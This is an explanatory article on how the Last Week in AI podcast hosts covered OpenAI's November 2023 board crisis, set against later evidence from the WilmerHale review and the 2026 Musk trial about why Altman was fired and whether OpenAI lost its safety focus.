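# Last Week in AI on the OpenAI Board Crisis of November 2023

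## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who were the two hosts?

*Last Week in AI* is a weekly podcast on which Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris discuss news about artificial intelligence. In November 2023 the biggest item was a fight over who ran OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had given its directors power over the business so that they could put its mission first. On Friday 17 November, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave. The crisis ended on 29 November, when OpenAI confirmed his return. It became a test case in corporate governance, the rules and bodies that decide who controls a company and who can overrule its managers.

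### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary venture-backed startup, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article from the Monday after the firing. They saw no workable way to set up a government project, and they decided against a startup because they did not want one profit-seeking company to hold the technology they hoped to build. That technology was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work.

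They set out to raise $1 billion, but it became clear that even this would not buy enough computing power. So in 2019 they created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the charity's board. Under the terms OpenAI (2019) described, investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the charity. The cap for the first round was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

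According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia law blog, the charity's board governed OpenAI LP, which owned most of a second company, OpenAI LLC. Microsoft held a minority share in OpenAI LLC, which *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put at 49 percent. Microsoft had started with $1 billion and by November 2023 had pledged as much as $13 billion. The investment did not give it a seat on the nonprofit board, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out. OpenAI LLC's operating agreement, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, gave the mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

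In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, and Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, drew the consequence that Microsoft could not tell the company what to do, whatever it had paid in. (This arrangement no longer exists. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out what replaced it in October 2025: a foundation and a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a duty to advance a stated mission and consider other people's interests besides its investors'.)

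In mid-November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and was an early funder of research on the long-term risks of AI.

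Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman with four of the board's six votes. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and four votes would not have been a majority of nine members.

### From the firing to the return

Altman learned of his dismissal on Friday 17 November, on a call that Sutskever had arranged the evening before. The board told Microsoft shortly afterwards but none of the other investors. OpenAI's management team found out from the public announcement.

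In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, though he was to stay on as an employee. They also described the majority of the board as independent of the company. This was true of the four-member board that remained, but that morning employees had held three of the six seats.

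Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers left as well. Microsoft was caught by surprise, but Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that he was committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team".

Murati spent her weekend in charge trying to get Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's offices for talks and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had spoken in favour of slowing down work on advanced AI. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote in a post, reprinted in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), that OpenAI had handled the removal "very badly". He promised that within 30 days he would hire an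 independent investigator, listen to staff and customers, and rebuild the management team.

Nadella also announced that night that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, so Microsoft had a place for Altman however the dispute ended. Nadella added that he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Neowin published *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* while people were still signing. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they would stay only if all the current directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead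 independent directors (they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd), and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for all of them, which gave the threat weight.

The signatories also accused the directors, in an account reprinted by Neowin, of telling senior managers that the ruin of OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". If a director did say this, it was a fair reading of the 2019 terms, which everyone at the company had signed. Under those terms the business existed to serve the mission, so in principle the mission could require the end of the business. But the terms gave the board no way to make people stay, and the company could have been left with 23 employees.

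Sutskever signed the letter. Three days after helping to remove Altman, he apologised in public and asked for him back. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply regrets" his part in it. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change his mind. His switch alone did not decide the matter, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes, and on Monday night they were holding out. One person close to the negotiations told reporters that the board was ready to find out how many employees would really quit.

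OpenAI was also under growing pressure from investors, customers and competitors. Venture capital investors were looking into legal action, and Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's early backers, called on Shear to quit. Some customers were approaching the rival labs Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble continued, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. Shear himself threatened to resign unless the directors who had hired him gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

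On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* listed the new board's three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, an existing director. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo, who had helped to fire Altman, kept his seat, while Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

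Eight days later OpenAI made the deal official in two messages to staff, one from Altman and one from Taylor, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The new directors also promised an independent review of what had happened. In December they hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and the firm finished in March 2024.

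### The show and its hosts

In episode #146, Last Week in AI's *ChatGPT's 1 year anniversary, DeepMind GNoME, Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* (2023), Kurenkov said the podcast had been running since March 2020. He said listens per episode had grown from 1,000 or perhaps 2,000 in 2022 to about 10,000 by late 2023, which he attributed to ChatGPT. The hosts do little reporting of their own. They summarise and comment on stories published by news outlets, companies and researchers, often quickly, and had about 50 to cover in episode #146. Both hosts were still presenting the show in March 2026, when they recorded episode 238 (Last Week in AI, 2026).

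Kurenkov had finished a PhD in AI at Stanford earlier in 2023 and joined a generative AI startup. Harris had co-founded Gladstone AI, a safety company that worked with people in national security and with the leading AI labs. The day before they recorded episode #146, he had testified to a committee of the Canadian Parliament about a bill that dealt partly with AI. Kurenkov joked that one of them was affecting the future of AI while the other was using it to make video games. The question of who controls an AI lab was closer to Harris's work than to Kurenkov's.

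### What the public knew when each episode appeared

Episode #143, Last Week in AI's *OpenAI CEO FIRED, Cruise halts driving, xAI’s Grok, DeepMind defines AGI* (2023), came out on Monday 20 November, in the middle of the crisis. The show notes, which list the episode's stories with links and starting times, put the item on Altman's firing at 02:53 and the next item at 12:00, so the Altman item ran for about nine minutes. They have no separate entry for Shear, the Microsoft offer or the staff letter. Nobody knew that day whether Altman would end up at OpenAI or Microsoft, or whether OpenAI would have any staff by the end of the week.

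The public also did not know why the board had fired him. Platformer collected four explanations that people inside OpenAI had given in three days. The first, from the board, concerned Altman's candour. Sutskever then told a staff meeting that the removal had been necessary to make sure that OpenAI built AGI "that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. But on Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the reason was not malfeasance or anything financial, business, safety or security related, and spoke of "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Finally, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", but did not say what the reason was.

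The two denials deserve some caution. Lightcap was on the management team, which had learned of the firing from the announcement, so he was passing on what others had told him afterwards. Shear had asked about the board's reasoning before he took the job, but he had held it for only hours, and his wording does not rule out a more general distrust in which safety played some part. Many people still assumed that safety was the cause. *Last Week in AI #246* (Last Week in AI, 2023), the podcast's companion newsletter from the same Monday, reported that the firing followed "a series of disagreements over the safety and commercialization of AI".

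Episode #144 of Last Week in AI, *OpenAI CEO UN-FIRED, Cruise founders quit, Meta video editing, LLMs can lie* (2023), is dated Friday 24 November. By then the public knew that Sam Altman would return as CEO. The hosts gave his reinstatement more than 18 minutes, twice as long as they had given his firing. The reason for the firing was still unclear. A day earlier, the Associated Press' *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023) noted that the old board had refused to elaborate on its statement about candour. The agreement to reinstate Altman was still only "in principle", and OpenAI did not announce Microsoft's observer seat until the following Wednesday.

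## What did the hosts say about the firing and the return?

Kurenkov and Harris talked about Altman for almost 28 minutes across episodes #143 and #144, but neither episode appears to have a public transcript. Their opinions are on record from December, when they returned to the subject in #146 and #147. In #146, Harris asked whether OpenAI would lose its focus on safety under a new board. In #147, Kurenkov attributed the firing to a loss of trust in Altman, though the podcast's newsletter had given a different explanation in November.

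### The November episodes and newsletters

The firing was the first story in Last Week in AI's *#143* (2023), and it got more time than any other. The hosts next spent four minutes on the products OpenAI had announced at its first developer event, and later four and a half minutes on President Biden's executive order on AI. The show notes are mostly headlines from the articles they discussed. The notes show what the hosts had been reading and how long they talked about it, but not whether they thought the board was right.

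The closest thing to a view from the show that week is the newsletter published the same Monday. Last Week in AI attributed the firing to disagreements over safety and commercialisation, and wrote that Altman had reportedly clashed with directors, Sutskever in particular. It stated the disagreements as fact, although OpenAI's chief operating officer had already denied that safety was the reason. The newsletter appeared under the publication's name, not Kurenkov's or Harris's, so it is weak evidence of what either of them said on the podcast that day.

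By Friday 24 November the hosts had another kind of explanation for the firing. Altman's return was again the longest item, well ahead of the ten minutes they gave to a second discussion of Biden's order. Under the item on his return, Last Week in AI's *#144* (2023) lists an article headlined "Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding". A feud among directors differs from a dispute over how fast to build and sell AI, though one could easily have contributed to the other. If the directors had been at odds for some time before 17 November, there may have been no single event for them to point to, which would partly explain the silence about the reason.

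The next newsletter, *Last Week in AI #247* (Last Week in AI, 2023), appeared on Monday 27 November and attributed Altman's return to "an intense pressure campaign and negotiations". That description fits the staff letter and Microsoft's job offers, but it leaves open who had pressed hardest. In #146, Harris named Microsoft.

### Q* and the share sale

On 30 November both hosts joined the news segment of another podcast, AI For Humans, for its episode *OpenAI Reunited, New AI Video Tools & WWE’s Xavier Woods* (2023). The episode's links include a report on Altman's return and a video about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI model. The AI For Humans presenters, Kevin and Gavin, then guest co-hosted Last Week in AI's *#145* (2023), released on 2 December.

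OpenAI had confirmed Altman's return three days earlier, but the show notes for #145 have no item on the announcement. The longest OpenAI story, at 13 minutes, was about Q* and had the headline "Unpacking the hype around OpenAI's rumored new Q* model". The word "hype" probably reflects the scepticism of whoever wrote the article, which the hosts may or may not have shared.

The hosts also spent a little over two minutes on a sale of OpenAI shares that would test the financial impact of the "leadership turmoil". OpenAI was private, so its shares had no daily market price. A sale so soon after the crisis would give some idea of what investors thought the company was worth with Altman back in charge. The price mattered to staff too, since some who signed the staff letter probably had money at stake in how the crisis ended.

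### How the hosts read OpenAI's official account

The hosts discussed OpenAI's post of 29 November in Last Week in AI's *#146* (2023). The episode was published late, on 12 December, about a week after they recorded it on the day Google released its Gemini model. The transcript is machine-made and misspells names, with Kurenkov appearing as "Koreshkov" and Altman at one point as "Sima". The rest of the wording probably contains small errors too.

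Harris introduced the post as OpenAI "framing what happened through its lens". He went through Altman's message person by person, looking at how Altman had tried to avoid directly addressing the dispute with each of them. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, who was leaving the board, and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. Harris found this slightly ominous, presumably because it suggested that Sutskever, the chief scientist, might not stay at the company.

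Harris found the passage about Toner very brief and "not quite direct". He told listeners that people believed she had been at the centre of much of the conflict on the board, and that Altman's clash with her might have been the immediate reason for the firing. This is the earliest explanation of the firing on record from either host, and it concerns Toner's relations with Altman, not safety or commercialisation.

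Harris also picked out a line in which Altman wrote that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company" but had never worked out how to show this on the organisation chart. Harris took it as a sign that Brockman would be more prominent from then on.

For Kurenkov, the post mainly marked the end of the affair. In #144 they had covered an agreement in principle, and now, he said, "the ink is dry". He then went through OpenAI's three immediate priorities:

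- to advance its research plan and invest further in safety;
- to keep improving and releasing its products and serving its customers;
- to build a board of diverse perspectives, improve the governance structure and oversee an independent review of the recent events.

Altman had also called the crisis a "wonderfully focusing time" for research and promised to turn it into an opportunity. Kurenkov said that OpenAI was carrying on with what it had been doing and that there had not been much more conversation about what had happened. He expected that "someone will figure it out", which in practice meant the independent review. OpenAI had settled who would run the company without telling the public why its directors had wanted someone else.

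### Would OpenAI lose its safety focus?

Harris then turned to corporate governance, which he said especially interested people who follow AI safety. OpenAI's founders had designed its board to promote safety. Now the board was changing, and it seemed to him that commercial pressure, "de facto" from Microsoft, was the reason. So he asked whether OpenAI would lose its safety focus, and said that it did not "necessarily look great".

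He did not explain how the pressure worked. Microsoft had no formal say over the board, so by "de facto" he most likely meant that its job offers left the directors to choose between giving way and losing most of the company's employees.

Harris based his expectations for what came next on the tone of the post. He read "stability stability stability" between the lines, most clearly in Taylor's message at the end. He took this to mean that the new leadership would not allow a repeat of November, and that nobody should expect the board to vote Altman out again. He thought the emphasis on stability partly reflected the interests of Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors.

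Harris did not spell out the last step of the argument. Stable leadership can help safety, since it is hard to work carefully in a lab in turmoil. But this promise of stability came from the board, whose job included removing the chief executive if necessary. Dismissal was the strongest power the nonprofit board had over the managers of the business. If the managers know that the directors will never use it again, the directors have much less leverage when, say, they want to hold back a product that the company wants to sell.

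Harris said that his reading of the subtext "may be wrong" and that listeners could draw their own conclusions. He said this directly after his remark about Altman not being voted out, so the caveat applies mainly to that prediction, but he hedged most of his other points too. He described Microsoft's influence as how things seemed to him and phrased the loss of safety focus as a question. The only step in his argument that he didn't hedge was the first, that OpenAI's board was designed to promote safety.

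A minute earlier, Kurenkov had read out that OpenAI's first priority included more investment in safety, which is some evidence against Harris's argument. Harris did not address this. He could have replied that safety work which managers choose to fund is no substitute for a board that can overrule them, because managers can also choose to stop funding it. The promise to improve governance is harder to dismiss, since it could have meant a stronger check on Altman. Kurenkov moved on to the next story without responding to the argument, so we can't tell from #146 whether he shared Harris's worry.

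A few minutes later the hosts discussed Altman's own investments. OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of AI chips from Rain, a startup in which Altman had apparently invested about $1 million. Harris said this was potentially a conflict of interest. The US government had also forced a Saudi-backed fund to sell its stake in Rain on national security grounds, and Harris called the whole thing a "Gordian knot". Neither host connected it with the firing or the new board. The deal does show why it mattered in practice who could overrule Altman, because an outside director would normally want to review a purchase from a company that the chief executive partly owns.

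### A second explanation of the firing

A week later the hosts returned to the reason for the firing in episode #147, which they recorded on 13 December and Last Week in AI (2023) released on the 17th. According to the podcast's published timings, they spent five minutes on a Bloomberg article that traced Altman's removal to "drawn-out tensions" and a Wall Street Journal interview with Toner. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the order of the turns shows that Kurenkov introduced the articles and Harris replied.

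Kurenkov warned that they still did not know all the details. In the Last Week in AI transcript, he said the general consensus was that the relationship between Altman and the board had broken down over a longer period. After Toner criticised OpenAI in a research paper, Altman tried to get her removed, which brought the existing tensions to a head. Kurenkov also mentioned reports that Altman had perhaps been a little manipulative and in some cases a little dishonest, though he found nothing very new in them. He said the directors could no longer trust Altman to lead OpenAI in its mission.

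He also said that the firing was not about Altman stealing money, OpenAI concealing a giant hack, or the board wanting to slow down commercialisation.

This last point contradicts the newsletter of 20 November, in which Last Week in AI named commercialisation as one cause. Kurenkov did not mention the change. His December account is much closer to the "breakdown in communication" that OpenAI's chief operating officer had described. It also drew on three more weeks of reporting and is probably the better of the two. Still, the "consensus" came from press accounts of a private dispute, and the board had not published an explanation.

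Harris's big update was that he now better understood what the board meant by "not consistently candid". He reported the claim that Altman had gone to different directors to get Toner off the board and had misrepresented their views to one another, trying to persuade them that other directors already shared his view of her. Harris suggested that the discovery of this might have helped turn Sutskever against Altman and so flipped the board. The other three directors could not have removed Altman without Sutskever.

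If the claim is true, it fits the board's public statement well, because directors can hardly oversee anyone if they can't rely on what they hear about each other's opinions. But Harris was passing on one side of the story. He told listeners that he had spoken to Toner a couple of times, had always found her smart and principled, and took what she said very seriously, though he kept calling it a claim.

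Kurenkov thought the interview with Toner contained almost nothing of note, though it broadly fit the story of a board at odds with its chief executive. Harris picked out one detail, that Toner had felt intimidated by a lawyer who told her she might face legal consequences. The lawyer's grounds were that she had a fiduciary duty to OpenAI's shareholders, meaning a legal duty to act in their interests. Harris thought Toner was right to disagree, because she sat on the board of a nonprofit and so her duty was to the public. The 2019 terms put OpenAI's Charter ahead of investors' returns, which supports at least his point about the shareholders.

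Harris called the story about Altman and the other directors concerning, particularly because Altman was now running OpenAI again and Toner was off the board. His question from #146 still applies even if safety was not the reason for the firing, because a board that will not dismiss its chief executive is no more able to act on distrust than on fear about the technology. Harris hoped that the independent review would establish what had happened and that its results would be reported.

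## How well does the hosts' reading fit what came out later?

Kurenkov attributed the firing to a loss of trust in Altman, and that explanation has held up well. Harris was partly right about Microsoft. Its job offer made the staff's threat to quit credible, but people inside OpenAI were trying to bring Altman back before Microsoft announced the offer. Harris's worry about OpenAI's safety focus is harder to judge because the evidence since 2023 is mixed.

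Much of that evidence comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and most of the people involved in the firing testified under oath.

### Was the firing about safety?

The independent review that Kurenkov and Harris were waiting for ended in March 2024. WilmerHale's lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the board fired Altman because of "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

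This is close to what Kurenkov had said three months earlier, and it contradicts the explanation in the podcast's newsletter of 20 November.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that checks Toner's claims, takes "mandate" in a legal sense. If that is right, WilmerHale found only that the directors did not have to fire Altman, which leaves open whether they had good reason to.

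OpenAI never released the full report. The board that published the summary had already rehired Altman and gave him back his board seat the same day, so it had an interest in how the findings sounded. It probably did not distort the main finding, though, because the directors who fired Altman have said much the same thing.

Toner gave her account in May 2024 on The TED AI Show, in the episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Altman replied that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

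Her examples vary in strength. According to the blog post, the one about ChatGPT is accurate but doubtful evidence of misconduct, since the underlying model had been available for eight months and nobody at OpenAI expected the chatbot to take off. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. At the trial, however, the former director Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

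One of Toner's claims looks wrong. She said Altman had been fired from his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that they had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She gave no details, but Murati later described something similar in video testimony covered in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

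A 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner before the firing apparently describes the same episode. Musk's lawyers questioned him about it on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had checked little of it. He had never spoken to the OpenAI lawyer whose advice Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

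So the memo and Murati's testimony amount to one witness's account. But Murati is more believable on this point because she was describing what Altman had told her directly, and she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

If Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, is right, Altman misled her about a safety check. That dispute is about candour, not whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, and neither Murati nor Sutskever is on record as saying it was. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made the same distinction at the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his view that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume that this had happened, so his opinion is not evidence that it did.

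WilmerHale's finding and Toner's complaint can therefore both be true. The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, some of which was about safety, and not to stop a product or slow the company down. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

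The accounts conflict more sharply over who started the move against Altman. Toner said it began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Sutskever's lawyer had earlier called the claim that he approached the board "categorically false". In his deposition, Sutskever said one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo after they talked about Altman. He also said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until enough of Altman's friends had left the board.

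Murati's part is unclear too. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati told the court that Altman had caused chaos and set executives against one another, but that she wanted him to stay. Perhaps she complained about him without expecting the board to act. But Toner claimed that two executives told the board he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI. If Murati was one of them, as several news reports suggested, that explanation doesn't fit well.

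All this counts against Harris's two more specific guesses, that the clash with Toner set off the firing and that Altman's alleged lies about her helped turn Sutskever against him. Toner said the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when he tried to push her off the board. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone since long before then, and he had little sympathy for Toner in the quarrel. He thought her paper criticising OpenAI was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

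### Did Microsoft's pressure decide the outcome?

Harris thought commercial pressure, in practice from Microsoft, had changed the board. At the trial, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nadella said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity, tried to stabilise OpenAI, and made contingency plans to hire Altman and his colleagues. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called Microsoft "instrumental" in the reinstatement and the choice of the new board. Microsoft was a defendant, so both men had a reason to describe its role as they did.

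Nadella's denial matters less than it may seem, because Microsoft did not need to demand anything once OpenAI's employees believed it would hire all of them. Before that, resigning would have meant giving up their work together and perhaps a lot of money. Microsoft's offer let them threaten to continue that work there under Altman.

But Microsoft did not create the staff's wish to have him back. Murati began working for his return over the weekend, before Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, quotes her as saying in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. It also includes a less flattering account from Toner, who said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the one who decided it.

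Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, saw the episode as a demonstration of employees' power, and the fact that 97 percent of the staff signed the letter supports his view. The signatures are less clear evidence of what the staff thought of Altman, because Toner listed several other reasons to sign. She said that some employees were about to make a lot of money from a sale of shares, that others loved their team or did not want to lose their job, and that many were afraid of what Altman might do to them if he came back. She also said that people inside the company had presented the choice as either Altman's immediate return or the end of OpenAI.

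Some of this is surely right, though nobody has shown how many people signed for each reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, refused to sign. He mentions the refusal in his account of his firing, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, warning that it is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. The account gives a little support to Toner's point about fear. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, and said he had not been worried about his own shares.

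The employees' motives hardly affected the outcome, because a threat to resign works the same way whether people make it out of loyalty or for money. Their motives do matter in judging whether the staff's support for Altman showed that the board had been wrong about him. The blog post treats that support as only modest evidence, which seems fair, especially as the employees had not seen the board's case.

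Casey Newton, who wrote Platformer's article on the crisis, thought the board had overestimated the strength of its position and explained itself badly. The deposition supports Newton's view. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. He called the process rushed and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. His memo suggested several people the board might want to talk to, but he knew of no attempt to follow this up.

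The staff letter complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, though they had 52 pages of it in a memo from Sutskever. He had sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and sharing it would probably have exposed Murati, who was by then interim chief executive and trying to bring Altman back. That may help explain why the directors stayed silent, but it meant they were asking 770 people to trust them over their own boss.

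The directors did look for another way out. According to Sutskever, they held a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever also confirmed that it was Toner who told executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think November 2023 was such a case.

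Microsoft's offer was probably necessary for the result, or at least for such a fast one, but it would have achieved little if the staff had been willing to work for Shear. Harris was right that the pressure was commercial, but he gave Microsoft too much credit for it, since many employees also had money at stake in OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI lose its safety focus?

The best evidence for Harris's worry came in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in protest. Leike had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Sutskever also left that month, but his departure is weaker evidence. He wrote at the time that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and he later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

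OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that year, along with the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI offered to let the teams' members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She said the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work.

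Campbell also worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The appointments of March 2024 fit her description. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board did keep its promise to improve governance, adding a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. These changes are useful, and the conflict-of-interest policy might have caught something like the Rain chip deal. But they depend on directors being willing to overrule Altman, and the board expressed full confidence in him when it announced the changes.

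OpenAI then changed the structure itself, completing its conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the business. OpenAI says the foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. So on paper, a nonprofit board can still remove a chief executive, at least by replacing the directors who keep him. But the two boards are closely linked, since Taylor chairs both.

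At the trial the lawyers argued mostly about money. Schizer said the nonprofit had given up significant value in the restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer said the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. That is a good answer to the complaint about value, but it does not address Harris's concern, because a charity can be very rich and still have little influence over how a company tests its models. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle the question about safety either, since the judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the risks of AI.

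However, OpenAI has let outsiders check at least one model before its release. In December 2024, when it announced o3, a model built to reason through hard problems, it invited people to apply to test the model's safety, as Harris said in Last Week in AI's *#195* (2025).

Four months later, though, the show notes for Last Week in AI's *#207* (2025) mentioned that people inside and outside OpenAI had criticized the company for cutting resources for safety testing.

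The invitation to test o3 is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI stopped caring about safety, since outsiders may find problems that a company would rather not hear about. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for help, because customers don't want an unsafe model. Harris feared that the board had lost the power to stop a release Altman wanted, and the invitation does not show that anyone could have stopped o3's release over his objections if the testers had found a serious fault.

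We also cannot tell what the old board would have done in the same position. It might have kept the Superalignment team together, but Leike might have left anyway, as many researchers change labs. The old board's record is mixed. It did not know about ChatGPT in advance, and it was in office when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, a deal that Schizer criticised on the same grounds as the restructuring. The board never had to judge a model like o3, which OpenAI announced a year after the crisis. If it had refused to give way in November 2023, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, where the board would have had no say over their work.

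### Did the hosts change their minds?

Kurenkov hosted episode #168, from May 2024, with guest host Gavin Purcell of AI For Humans. The Last Week in AI show notes list a segment of almost eight minutes on Altman and Brockman going "on the defensive after top safety researchers quit", but they do not include either host's opinion of it.

Last Week in AI #195 was recorded on 4 January 2025, soon after OpenAI set out its plan to restructure. In the transcript, Harris no longer put his worry as a question, and said that the plan was "fundamentally just gutting" the nonprofit. OpenAI had complained that its existing structure did not let the nonprofit easily do more than control the business. Harris replied that control was the whole point. He agreed with Leike, who was disappointed that a mission to make AGI benefit everyone was giving way to charity work in areas such as health and education.

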